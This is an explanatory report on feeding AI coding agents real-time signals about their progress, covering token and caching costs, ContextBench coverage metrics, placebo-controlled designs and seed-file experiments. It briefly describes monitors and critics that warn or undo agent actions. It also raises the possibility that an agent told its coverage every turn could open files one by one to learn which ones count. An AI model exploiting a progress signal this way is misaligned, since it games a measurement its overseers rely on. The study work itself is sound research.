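# Real-time feedback to AI agents: do signals about relevant context improve accuracy and reduce cost?

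## What a signal during a run is, and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, and analysts use them to search large collections of documents. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first turn to the final answer, and a trajectory is the full record of a run.

Long runs are expensive, and some of the spending doesn't improve accuracy. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and change requests from software projects. They ranked each task's four runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while repeated views and edits of the same file became much more frequent in the expensive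 runs.

A signal is text about an agent's own progress or situation that is added to its input during a run. For example, an agent that has opened the same file five times might try something else if a signal included that count. A good signal might both raise accuracy and lower cost, but a bad one lengthens the input and can disrupt a run that was going well.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. A program around the model, the harness, assembles an input from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds either with a final answer or with a tool call, often after some written reasoning. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the input and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle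 repeats until the model stops calling tools. A turn, as the word is used here, is one model response together with the tool result that follows it. (Bolin uses "turn" for a whole exchange with the user, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.)

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program rejects the date 29 February 2028. On turn 1 the model reads its instructions and the report, reasons that the date-checking code is probably at fault, and searches the project for "February", which returns six file names. On turn 2 the model reads everything from turn 1 plus the six file names, and opens the first file, which holds only month names. On turn 3 it searches for "February" again and gets the same six file names.

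A signal could enter this run in any of three ways. The harness could add a line under the second list of file names, noting that the search has returned the same result twice. It could insert a separate message before turn 4, where a user message would normally go. Or it could offer a status tool and leave the agent to call it.

Working systems use all three routes. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes ToolPulse, software that monitors agents. In one example, a bug-fixing agent issued the same search command on three consecutive steps, ToolPulse added a reminder to the search result, and the agent switched to running tests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a script that runs after a tool call can similarly add text to the model's input, according to Anthropic's documentation. The repair system in *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)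 either appends its corrections to a tool result or inserts an artificial user message. INDEXACT, the search system in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), uses the third route, keeping the current set of candidate documents on a server where the agent can work with it through its own tool calls. A signal on request costs nothing when the agent does not need it, but an agent stuck in a loop may never request one.

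A signal in this sense is information about the run, such as a note that the calendar program has now returned the same error four times. Ordinary tool results don't count as signals, including the error message itself, which describes the program.

Advice given before a run also differs from a signal during it, because the advice cannot depend on what happens in the run. Its influence may also weaken as the run goes on. Zhao and colleagues measured this on 173 reruns of simulated customer-service tasks, each of which began with a diagnosis of the previous failure. They counted a rerun as adherent until it first broke one of the diagnosis's instructions. Immediately after the start, 99% of reruns were adherent, falling to 71% by the fifth tool call and about 50% by the thirteenth. Because a rerun could not count as adherent again after one breach, the decline probably overstates how far the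 agents abandoned the advice. It is still a reason to deliver some guidance when it applies.

A signal during a run changes only the text the model reads, not its weights. A training reward, by contrast, is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, and the agent doesn't need to read it.

### Kinds of signal

Signals differ in what they report. The messages below are illustrations, not quotations from any system.

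| What the signal reports | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Context found | "You have read three of the four files this fix needs." | The known answer, or a model's estimate |
| Search state | "Your query matches 212 documents. You have opened six." | A count from the search engine |
| Budget | "You have used 24 of your 40 turns." | A counter in the harness |
| Repetition | "This search has returned the same result three times." | A fixed rule |
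| Predicted failure | "This run is likely to fail." | A second model |

A signal's source matters as much as its content. A fixed rule takes little compute and counts exactly, but the count may be a poor guide to progress. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor whose warning begins "You have performed 14 consecutive exploration operations without progress." The lack of progress is only inferred from the count, and some bugs take 14 searches to find. The same monitor once had a rule that stopped long runs, but its developers switched that rule off after finding in their records that tasks going beyond 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

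A second model, called a critic, can judge things that no simple rule captures, such as whether a line of reasoning has gone wrong. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, labeling each step with the final outcome of its run. When the critic predicted failure, the system either appended a warning or undid the agent's last action. Undoing an action is not a signal, but it is an intervention, which is anything done to a run from outside the agent, including stopping it.

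An oracle signal comes from the known answer, so it isn't available for a bug that is still unsolved. In the calendar example, an experimenter who has the correct fix can compute exact coverage, the share of the needed files that the agent has read so far. Oracle signals are useful for estimating the most that a given kind of signal could help. If an agent does no better with a perfect signal, a more accurate detector for that signal is unlikely to help.

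### What a signal costs

Providers count and price model input and output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness sends the whole history back on every turn, so the agent pays for the same text many times. Let the starting input be c tokens and let each turn add g tokens, made up of the model's response and the tool result. The model reads c tokens on turn 1, c + g on turn 2, and c + (t − 1)g on turn t. Over T turns,

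total input = T·c + g·T(T − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With c = 5,000, g = 2,000 and T = 40, the total is 200,000 + 1,560,000, or 1.76 million tokens. Only 83,000 of these are distinct, so the model reads each one about 21 times on average.

The same arithmetic applies to signals. If the harness adds a single 100-token warning after turn 10, the model reads it on each of the 30 remaining turns, which adds 3,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the total. *Your Agent Has a Genome* puts its warnings at 50 to 100 tokens each and calls the cost negligible, which is right for an occasional warning. But 100-token signals after every turn accumulate in the history. They raise g from 2,000 to 2,100 and add 78,000 tokens, or 4.4%, if the run stays at 40 turns.

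The number of turns matters far more. If the signal shortens the run to 36 turns, the total falls to about 1.50 million tokens, 15% below the run without a signal. Saving one turn is enough to offset the tokens the signal adds, since the fortieth turn alone reads 83,000 tokens. If a signal leads the agent to do extra checks, the added turns raise the total in the same way.

Token counts are not yet a bill. When the beginning of an input exactly matches an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored computation and charge less for that part, which is then "cached". Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, found that the price lists they cite, as of October 2026, set cached input at 0.025 to 0.1 of the uncached price and output at five to six times the uncached price. They compute cost as the sum of three streams, each at its own price. With a tenth-price cache and fivefold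 output, that is

cost = uncached input + 0.1 × cached input + 5 × output.

In the 40-turn example, each token is new once and cached afterwards, so 95% of the input is cached. That is close to the 94–98% that Yang and colleagues report in their own experiments and the 95.6% they cite for 8,058 sessions with commercial coding agents. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of uncached input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The table applies these prices to the example, assuming the model writes 400 tokens per turn. It leaves out the surcharge that some providers add for storing text in the cache.

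| Run | Input tokens | Bill | Change in bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, 40 turns | 1,760,000 | $1.65 | – |
| Signal every turn, 40 turns | 1,838,000 | $1.71 | +3.4% |
| Signal every turn, 39 turns | 1,751,100 | $1.65 | −0.4% |
| Signal every turn, 36 turns | 1,503,000 | $1.46 | −11.4% |
| Signal every turn, 44 turns | 2,206,600 | $1.97 | +19.3% |

Caching reduces the money saved by avoiding a turn, because most of the input on that turn would have been cheap. The fortieth turn costs about 5 cents in input and 1 cent in output, while all the signals in a 39-turn run cost 5.4 cents. Avoiding that one turn barely pays for the signals, and only when the saved output is counted along with the input.

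Because of the discount, the cost of a signal also depends on its position. If a developer keeps one status line at the top of the input and overwrites it each turn, the bill in the example rises to about $9.20, because the changed line breaks the match with the previous input and everything after it is charged at full price. The bill rises even though overwriting keeps old signals from accumulating and adds only 4,000 tokens over the run instead of 78,000. Bolin reports that, to avoid breaking the match, Codex where possible appends a new message when a setting such as the working directory changes during a run, and leaves the earlier message as it was.

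The cost of a long message is harder to recoup. In their caching experiments, Yang and colleagues gave coding agents a package of retrieved code of up to about 14,000 tokens, 140 times the length of the signal in the example. The agents took fewer turns, but their runs cost 33–42% more when cached input was charged at a tenth of the full price.

A critic also costs money to run. One that reads the agent's whole history on every turn processes as many tokens as the agent does. Even at a tenth of the agent's prices, with the same cache discount, this reading would add about 13 cents to the $1.65 run, more than twice the cost of the signals themselves. A critic that reads only the last few steps costs less, but it cannot detect that the agent is repeating something it tried 20 turns ago.

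Cost also depends on how often the agent succeeds. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) therefore uses cost per successful execution, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose half of the $1.65 runs succeed, so each success costs $3.31. A signal that leaves the run at 40 turns but raises the success rate to 55% lowers the cost per success to $3.11, even though each run costs more. If a signal instead cuts the run to 36 turns but lowers the success rate to 44%, each run costs less, but the cost per success rises from $3.31 to $3.33.

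### The two comparisons

To measure a signal's total effect on accuracy and cost, an experiment has to run the same agent on the same tasks under the same limits, with and without the signal. The recovery rate is how often the signal rescues runs that would have failed, and the disruption rate is how often it spoils runs that would have succeeded. These two effects can cancel out, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

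Chance variation makes the comparison hard. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a single task took from 7 to 18 turns under one configuration. With this much variation, detecting a saving of four turns in 40 takes many tasks, preferably with several runs of each.

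Even a clear difference could come from the presence of a message rather than the information in it, because any added message lengthens the input, interrupts the sequence of tool calls, and may prompt the model to reconsider what it was doing. The experimenter therefore also needs a placebo message of similar length, in the same place and at the same moments, that carries no useful information. If a signal appears only when a critic predicts failure, its timing also carries information, so a further control is to intervene equally often but at random moments, as Vasudev and colleagues did.

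*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) uses a simple form of this design to test whether simulated financial agents keep to an assigned investment style. One group read its mandate only at the start, a second also received legal boilerplate of matching length at every step, and a third received the mandate again at every step. A classifier then used the agents' written reasoning to estimate the probability that they were following the intended style. The average was 66.5% with the mandate only at the start, 62.7% with added boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. Repeating boilerplate did not raise the average, so the gain came from the mandate's content. Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their code package. Relevant code reduced reading and searching by 6.6 commands per run, while random code of equal length left them almost unchanged.

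The two comparisons can give different answers. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested 290 pairings of a small code model with a programming exercise it had already failed eight times. Showing the model its failed program with facts from the test run solved a net 15 more cases than showing it the same program with generic remarks in the same layout, so the facts evidently helped. But feedback with facts solved 26 cases in total, the same number as discarding the failed program and letting the model start over. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short exercises, not long agent runs, and İşcan cautions that a tie in one sample does not prove the two methods equal. Still, a signal to an agent can likewise outperform a placebo and not be worth sending, if a fresh attempt works just as well.

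The placebo separates the effect of the signal's information on cost from the effect of adding text. It takes up as many tokens as the signal, so any difference in cost between the two comes from what the agent did with the information. The difference between the placebo and no message is the cost of the text itself plus that of any distraction it causes.

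## Measuring whether a coding agent has found the relevant code

A message such as "You have read three of the four files this fix needs" requires a list of those files. Experts can draw up that list by hand for a bug that someone has already fixed. *ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides such lists for 1,136 coding tasks from 66 software projects in eight programming languages, and measures how much of the listed code agents found.

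### How experts marked the relevant code

Li and colleagues pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. They removed duplicates and kept the harder tasks, meaning those that few published agents had solved or whose accepted fix changed many files or widely separated parts of a project. The results therefore aren't representative of the average bug report.

For each task, an annotator started from the accepted fix and followed the code's dependencies to the functions that the changed lines call, the classes they inherit from and the data that flows into them. The annotator's instructions were to mark all the code needed to resolve the issue and as little else as possible. The marked code, called the task's gold context, averages four files, 20 functions or classes and 460 lines. Marking it took an expert about 40 minutes per task.

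Li and colleagues checked whether the marked code was enough by giving it to GPT-5, with nothing else from the project, and allowing five attempts at a fix. If at least one attempt passed the tests, a second annotator removed anything redundant. If all five failed, up to two more annotators marked the task from scratch, and the annotators then agreed on a final version. A gold context could therefore enter the benchmark because the annotators agreed on it, even if no fix had passed. A passing fix doesn't prove that the context is complete either, since a model that memorized a public project during training might succeed with some of the necessary code missing.

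### Coverage and precision, turn by turn

Let G be the set of gold lines and A the set of all lines the agent has read so far. Then

coverage = (lines in both A and G) / (lines in G)

precision = (lines in both A and G) / (lines in A).

Suppose the calendar program that rejects 29 February 2028 has a gold context of 100 lines: 40 lines in dates.py, which checks dates; 20 lines in leap.py, which holds the leap-year rule; and 40 lines in forms.py, where the web form has its own copy of the check. An agent reads code on five turns.

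| Turn | Code read on this turn | Distinct lines so far | Gold lines so far | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | months.py, lines 1–100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | dates.py, lines 1–100 | 200 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | dates.py, lines 41–80 again | 200 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | leap.py, lines 1–50 | 250 | 60 | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | dates.py, lines 51–150 | 300 | 60 | 60% | 20% |

After turn 5, a message built from these figures would read, "You have read 60% of the code this fix needs. 20% of the code you have read is relevant." The first sentence could keep an agent from repairing only dates.py and stopping, since the agent would learn that it is missing something, though not that it is missing the web form. The second sentence is harder to act on, because the agent has already read months.py and because precision was also 20% after turn 2, when the agent had found less of the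 relevant code.

Sending the message on every turn would reveal more. The jump from 0% to 40% on turn 2 shows that dates.py is relevant, and an agent could keep opening files one at a time to see which ones raise the number. An experiment with true coverage would therefore test relevance labels for individual files as well as progress reports.

*ContextBench* also measures efficiency, redundancy and usage drop. Efficiency is the average coverage across turns, here (0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 60)/5 = 40%, and is higher when the agent finds the gold lines early. Redundancy is the share of each turn's reading that the agent had already read, averaged from turn 2 onward, here (0 + 100 + 0 + 50)/4 = 37.5%. The agent must also submit a list of the code it used with its patch, and usage drop is the share of the gold lines it read that are missing from this list. If this agent lists only the 40 gold lines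 in dates.py, it leaves out 20 of the 60 it read, so its usage drop is 33%.

The benchmark also computes its main coverage and precision scores from the submitted list, not from everything the agent read. In the example, the list has 40% coverage and 100% precision, while everything the agent read has 60% coverage and 20% precision. A signal during the run would have to use what the agent has read so far, because the list doesn't exist until the end.

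Whether an agent counts as having found the relevant code also depends on the unit of measurement. Li and colleagues score files, blocks (functions and classes) and lines separately. In one of their case studies, an agent repairing the Python library Requests read two methods of a class but not its constructor, the function that creates objects of that class. Its patch passed the constructor something it could not handle, and 26 tests failed. A message based on files alone would still have listed the class's file as found.

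### What the agents found and what they used

Li and colleagues ran four models in the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, on a subset of 500 tasks. Coverage and precision below are for lines in the submitted list. Cost per success is the cost per task divided by the success rate.

| Model | Reading steps | Lines per step | Cost per task | Success | Cost per success | Coverage | Precision | Usage drop |
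|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119 | $0.45 | 47.2% | $0.95 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 30 | $0.76 | 53.0% | $1.43 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26 | $0.38 | 36.4% | $1.04 | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 12 | $0.91 | 40.2% | $2.26 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% |

The paper concludes that all the models favor recall, its word for coverage, over precision. Its figures support this for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the line and block levels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 had higher precision than coverage at every level. The conclusion fits a second experiment better, in which five agents all used GPT-5, because coverage exceeded precision in 13 of 15 comparisons.

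The paper also says that models that balance the number and size of their reading steps succeed more often at lower cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5, its example of balance, succeeded most often but cost 69% more per task than GPT-5. It also found gold code earliest (efficiency 0.658) and reread the most (redundancy 0.708).

The usage drop bears most directly on signals. If the figures are read as line-level averages, dividing coverage by the share kept gives a rough estimate of how much gold code each model had opened: 74% for GPT-5, 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72% for Devstral 2 and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this estimate, Devstral 2 opened about as much gold code as the two strongest models but then listed far less of it. A coverage message would have shown good progress in those runs without addressing the omissions. However, the list is the agent's own account, so the agent may have ignored the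 omitted code or merely not mentioned it.

These four models are from 2025, and they were still the only ones on the public *ContextBench* leaderboard in March 2026. Newer figures on rereading come from *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,200 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.5 Plus. It counted a read as redundant only if a single earlier read had covered all the same content. Such rereading occurred in 64–92% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and accounted for 5–11% of the cost.

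About half of the rereading in Claude Code happened because the main agent sent a subagent to explore, received a summary, and later opened the same code itself. This complicates any measure of coverage, because if the harness counts the subagent's reading, the main agent gets credit for code that has never been in its input.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Li and colleagues report that models with higher coverage tend to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.93 between line coverage and success across the four models. With only four points, though, unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. The models also differ in many ways besides coverage. A more capable model is likely to be better at both finding and repairing code, and a model that remembers a fix from training can succeed while reading little. Li and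 colleagues suspected such contamination in Devstral 2, which in one run wrote 107 commands in a single response before seeing any of their results.

The pattern is weaker among agents that use the same model. Of the five agents using GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent had the highest line coverage, 60.6%, but only the fourth-highest success rate, 47.2%. SWE-agent and OpenHands each covered about 47% of the gold lines and solved 49.0% of the tasks.

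*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later study, has a much better comparison. It had 13 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, make 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks in the game editor Roblox Studio. On 37 of the tasks, it measured the share of the objects used by a reference solution that the agent had inspected before changing them. After adjusting for differences between tasks and between models, inspecting all of these objects rather than none was associated with a success rate 13.4 percentage points higher on tasks that change a game scene (95% interval 1.2 to 25.7) and 9.8 points higher on tasks that only require writing scripts (3.6 to 16.0). The association remained when comparing only attempts by the same model at the same task.

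So differences in model ability don't fully explain the link between coverage and success. But the study didn't set how much each agent inspected, so coverage may not be what causes success. An attempt that begins with a correct guess about the problem will tend to reach both the right objects and the right solution, and the guess may explain both. Turkel and colleagues therefore describe their measures as unproven signals worth testing.

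For a coverage message to help, it has to lead the agent to the missing code, and having that code has to lead to a better fix. *The Missing Complement* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step by controlling what the model could read. In 52 separate repair decisions, two models received code excerpts and had to identify the places that needed changing. Replacing one required piece of a complete set with other code lowered the precision of the models' choices by 12.3 points for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 11.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Full repairs showed the same pattern, with 11 of 23 tasks fixed when the evidence was complete and 8 when one piece was missing, but 23 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

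The same experiment suggests that a percentage can be a poor measure of progress. A better retrieval method raised the share of requirements met from 42% to 52%, without a clear improvement in either model's choices. Raising the share from 48% to 100% brought the gains of 11 to 12 points. An agent that moves from 40% to 50% coverage may be barely closer to a correct fix if it still lacks an essential piece.

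None of this tests the first step, which is finding the missing code. An agent told that it hasn't found 40% of the relevant code still has to search for it, and each extra search adds to the cost.

### Experiments during a run

No published experiment appears to have given a coding agent its true coverage, or a numerical estimate of it, during a run and measured the effect on accuracy and cost. *ContextBench* proposes using context measurements to guide agents but reports no such test. The published scoring software, EuniAI's *ContextBench*, scores a saved trajectory after the run.

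The closest experiment gave the agent verbal advice. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) describes Ada, an agent that reads a software project and explains it, for example by tracing how a feature works. In 24 runs with GPT-4.1, a panel of judge models read the agent's trajectory after each turn and reported to another model, the coach. The coach could pass the tool result through unchanged, add a hint to it, or reject the agent's attempt to finish, with an explanation.

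Coaching made the agent more active, but its conclusions were less well supported by the code it had read. Zhuo and Liu describe agents shifting from exploring to repeatedly attempting a conclusion. One explanation they consider is that the coach lost the most useful criticism by merging several into a single instruction.

This result is a reason for caution about outside advice in general, but only weak evidence about coverage. The coach sent no coverage figure, the study tested only one model, from early 2025, and other models rather than tests judged the explanations. The study also had no placebo, so the interruptions could have caused the harm rather than the hints' content.

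*DeepRepoQA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about software projects and uses feedback closer to a coverage signal. Before each new action, a second model reviews the search so far. If the agent has studied the main classes of an extension but not the function that loads it, the review can name that function as the next target. This is more useful than a percentage because it identifies what is missing. But the review also warns of repetition and points out conflicting evidence, so even comparing the system with and without it would not isolate the effect of reporting what is missing.

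*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) measured the complexity and test coverage (the share of the program that the tests execute) of the code that agents were writing, and sent them the results while they worked. Agents that received both measurements used about 61,000 more tokens on average. Excluding cases where token use was an upper-bound estimate lowers this figure to 34,000, with an interval that just includes zero. On one benchmark, rerunning the tests to update test coverage took a median of 33–44% of the model's own working time. Coverage of a gold context would take much less time to update, because the harness only has to compare line numbers.

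The direct experiment is therefore feasible with the *ContextBench* data. One group of agents would receive the true figure after each turn, a second would receive a figure from a different task, and a third would receive no message. Short messages would add little cost, so the effect on total cost would depend mainly on whether agents stopped sooner or searched longer.

### Estimating coverage without the answer

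Without a gold context, estimating coverage requires guessing how much code the fix needs in total. If the guess leaves out required code, the estimate will be too high, and the agent may stop searching too early. Suppose a second model lists the date check and the leap-year rule for the calendar bug but overlooks the web form. After turn 4, estimated coverage is 100% but true coverage is 60%, so the message encourages the agent to stop before it has found the web form.

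The simplest substitute for true coverage is a count of what the agent inspects. Turkel and colleagues counted the distinct objects an agent inspects before its first change, which requires no knowledge of the solution. On tasks that change a scene, this count predicted success almost as well as true coverage did. On script-writing tasks, its association with success was small and uncertain, and it nearly vanished after controlling for true coverage. A count of files read may therefore be a reasonable signal for some tasks and misleading for others.

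A map of which files call or import one another gives a more specific estimate. If an agent has changed one file and never opened three that depend on it, the harness can name those three. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave agents such a map as a tool. On tasks with hidden dependencies (related files that a text search is unlikely to find), agents with the tool scored 99.4% on the study's coverage measure, against 76.2% without it. But agents used the tool in only 42% of all trials, and in the other 58% they scored 80.2%, no better than agents without it. The harness could instead add the names of unread connected files to a tool result, so that the agent sees them without having to use the map. In a large project, though, most files connected to a given file have nothing to do with the bug, and the agent might read them all.

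Feng and colleagues use a language model to judge what an agent is missing. Their benchmark stops coding agents at 500 points partway through their work, and experts listed what each agent still needed for its next decision. Simple retrieval did badly at finding this. In a pilot with 21 such points, 53% of the top ten results were code the agent had already read when the search query included the agent's current state, compared with 18% when the query was just the bug report. Their method uses three model calls to choose excerpts as a set. It found everything needed within five excerpts in 73.0% of cases when given a prepared pool of candidates that always contained a complete answer, and in 38.8% when it had to find candidates in the whole project.

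At that rate, a message listing what the agent still lacks would be incomplete more often than not. Each estimate would also cost about 1.5 cents, so repeating it on all 40 turns of the $1.65 run in the previous section would add about 60 cents, or 36%. A developer would do better to run it only at a few points, such as before the agent's first edit or before it submits its patch.

### When more than one fix is valid

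A gold context comes from one accepted fix, and another fix might need different code. In the calendar example, a programmer could make the web form use the check in dates.py and replace the program's leap-year rule with the one in Python's standard library. The programmer could write that fix without reading leap.py. An agent writing the same fix would have read everything it needed at 80% coverage, but the message would prompt it to look for 20 more lines.

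Li and colleagues examined this problem on 82 tasks for which they had at least two working patches. They traced a gold context from each patch, then divided the number of elements the two contexts shared by the number of distinct elements across both. This ratio averaged 0.95, where 1 means the contexts are identical, and they conclude that the gold contexts are reliable.

That seems right for comparing models over hundreds of tasks, but it is less reassuring for a signal, which acts on one run at a time. An average of 0.95 could mean that every pair of contexts differed slightly, or that 78 pairs were identical and four had nothing in common. Li and colleagues also describe the patches as semantically equivalent, so the check covers only different ways of writing the same solution.

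A gold context may also contain code that a particular agent doesn't need, so 100% coverage is not always a sensible target. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, gave a model the exact places to edit in 70 multi-file tasks. Adding an outline of the rest of each file did not increase the number of issues resolved. However, a sample of 70 could miss a modest benefit, and an agent that has to find the place to edit needs more context than one that starts there.

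Feng and colleagues' benchmark handles alternatives better. For each decision, experts listed the requirements and every excerpt they would accept for each one. An agent has enough context when it has met every requirement, using any of the accepted excerpts, and 124 of the 500 cases have more than one complete solution. A message based on such a list could read "You have met two of three requirements", and it would not penalize an agent for taking an alternative route that the experts had foreseen. An agent with a valid fix that no expert had thought of would still get a message that something was missing.

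## Giving a coding agent relevant files at the start

Several published experiments have given a coding agent relevant code before its first turn, but none appears to have told an agent its true coverage during a run. Although code supplied at the start isn't a signal, these experiments help estimate how useful a coverage message could be, because leading an agent to the relevant files is unlikely to help much more than giving it those files at the start.

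### The seed experiment

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests how well agents find files, without asking them to make changes. In one kind of task, the agent uses the output of a failing test to find the source file at fault. In another, it looks for the tests related to a code change. In a third, it looks for the other files a programmer must read to act on a reviewer's comment. The correct answers come from the project's history, such as the source files that developers changed to make the failing test pass.

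In recorded runs on 287 such tasks, three agents each touched no relevant file in 27–35% of cases. Embedding search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, could have helped with some of these. In 17% of the tasks, one agent touched no relevant file, but the search had one among its top 20 results. In another 10%, the agent touched a relevant file, but the search had none in its top 20.

To test whether search results help, Qin and Xie took 45 tasks, 15 of each kind, and varied the files the agent had at the start, called the seed. The agent was always GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and it attempted each task once with each of six seeds:

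- no files;
- random files, none of them relevant;
- files from a lexical search, which matches words in the task to file names and contents;
- files from an embedding search;
- files from a hybrid search, which merges the embedding ranking with one based on the structure of the repository (the project's collection of files);
- the relevant files themselves, as an oracle.

The hybrid search gives a file 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each ranking and adds the points. A file ranked fifth in both scores 2/65, or 0.031. A file ranked first in one and missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016, so the method favors files that appear in both rankings.

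The agent could list directories, search, read files and submit an answer of up to three files. It had at most 16 tool calls and 8,000 tokens of further reading, and it could not edit code or run tests. The score was file F1, which combines precision and coverage, both counted in files:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

An agent that submits three files, including the only relevant one, has a precision of 1/3, a coverage of 1 and an F1 of 0.5.

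| Seed | File F1 | Reached a relevant file | Tool calls | Seed tokens | Tokens read later | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 51% | 3.7 | 0 | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| Random | 0.34 | 73% | 8.5 | 2,430 | 3,680 | 6,110 |
| Lexical | 0.40 | 80% | 6.2 | 3,060 | 2,240 | 5,310 |
| Embedding | 0.37 | 76% | 5.5 | 3,200 | 2,050 | 5,250 |
| Hybrid | 0.40 | 80% | 5.4 | 3,300 | 1,860 | 5,160 |
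| Oracle | 0.63 | 100% | 4.2 | 1,780 | 1,740 | 3,520 |

The oracle seed nearly doubled F1. Lexical and hybrid search each produced about a quarter of that gain. An agent that submitted exactly the files in the oracle seed would have scored at or near 1, but the oracle score was well below 1, so the agent must often have added irrelevant files or left out relevant ones.

Giving the agent random files at the start raised the share of runs that reached a relevant file from 51% to 73%, even though none of the files provided were relevant. This is probably because the agent searched for longer. It made fewer than four of its 16 permitted calls on average when given no files, and more than twice as many when given random ones. The final answer barely improved, with F1 rising by only 0.02.

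Starting the agent with relevant files used fewer tokens than starting it with random files, which serve as a placebo, but more than starting it with none. After a hybrid seed, the agent read half as much as it did after a random one, and 13% less than with no seed. But the model also has to read the seed itself. With the seed included, the hybrid total is 2.4 times the total with no seed, and even the oracle total is 65% higher than with no seed.

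The bill would probably be even worse, because the seed stays in the input on every later turn. If each tool call takes one turn, the hybrid seed alone adds about 17,900 input tokens over a run. Everything the unseeded agent read would add fewer than 8,000, even if it had all been in the input from the first turn. Caching would make most of those repeated tokens cheap, but the seed would still cost more than the unseeded agent's reading.

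### Tasks that went worse with a seed

F1 fell on many individual tasks, which the averages don't show. With the hybrid seed, it rose on 19 tasks and fell on 15 (33% of tasks). With the oracle seed, it rose on 29 and fell on eight (18%). An agent given the right files can score lower if it found them without help in the unseeded run and adds other files in the seeded run.

It is unclear how many of the losses the seeds caused, because each combination of task and seed had only one run. A second set of runs with no seed would have scored higher on some tasks and lower on others, and without one, the size of that variation is unknown. Random seeds also lowered F1 on 15 tasks, so the hybrid losses may not be due to poor search results.

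The oracle gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seed made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 8 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments, while one at least as uneven as 19 to 15 would occur in about 60% of them. The small differences in F1 among the three search methods are therefore not a good reason to choose one over another.

*CodeGrep* (2026), which trains a model to search code for other agents, assumes that an irrelevant file in the seed does more harm than a missing one. An irrelevant file lengthens the input and distracts the agent, while the agent can often find a missing file itself. Qin and Xie's results with random seeds support this assumption on cost, but the random seeds did not lower average accuracy.

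### When the repository has no relevant file

Sometimes the repository contains no relevant file to use as a seed. In one case from the benchmark, a user of the testing tool pytest reports an error on Windows with Python 3.13.0. The defect is in Python itself, so no file in the pytest repository needs fixing. The benchmark has 50 natural cases like this, in which maintainers traced the problem to another project, an external service or a user's mistake. It also has 32 artificial cases that pair a report with the wrong repository.

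A search engine returns its best matches even when they are poor. Qin and Xie therefore tested a rule that returns nothing when the top result's score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using four fifths of the repositories and tested it on the rest, rotating until every repository had been in the test set. A case counted as a success if the system correctly returned nothing or if it returned a relevant file in the top 20 results.

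With natural and artificial cases pooled, the rule seemed to help lexical search, whose success rate rose from 46.1% to 49.6%. But lexical search had returned nothing for all 32 wrong repositories and for only 34% of the natural cases. When Qin and Xie removed the artificial cases and set new thresholds, the rule made all three search methods worse. (BM25 in the table is a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query.)

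| Search method | Returned results when a relevant file existed | Returned nothing when none existed | Success with the rule | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 42.3% | 58.0% | 29.4% | 49.9% |
| Embedding | 37.7% | 94.0% | 33.4% | 48.9% |
| BM25 | 18.8% | 98.0% | 22.0% | 46.3% |

The embedding search correctly suggested no file in 47 of the 50 natural cases where none was relevant, but it also suggested none in about 215 of the 345 cases where a relevant file existed. This was partly because Qin and Xie gave the two groups equal weight when choosing the threshold, although cases with a relevant file were about seven times as common. A more lenient threshold would have done less harm. Lexical search had a more basic problem, since its decisions were right only 50.2% of the time when averaged over the two groups, which is no better than chance.

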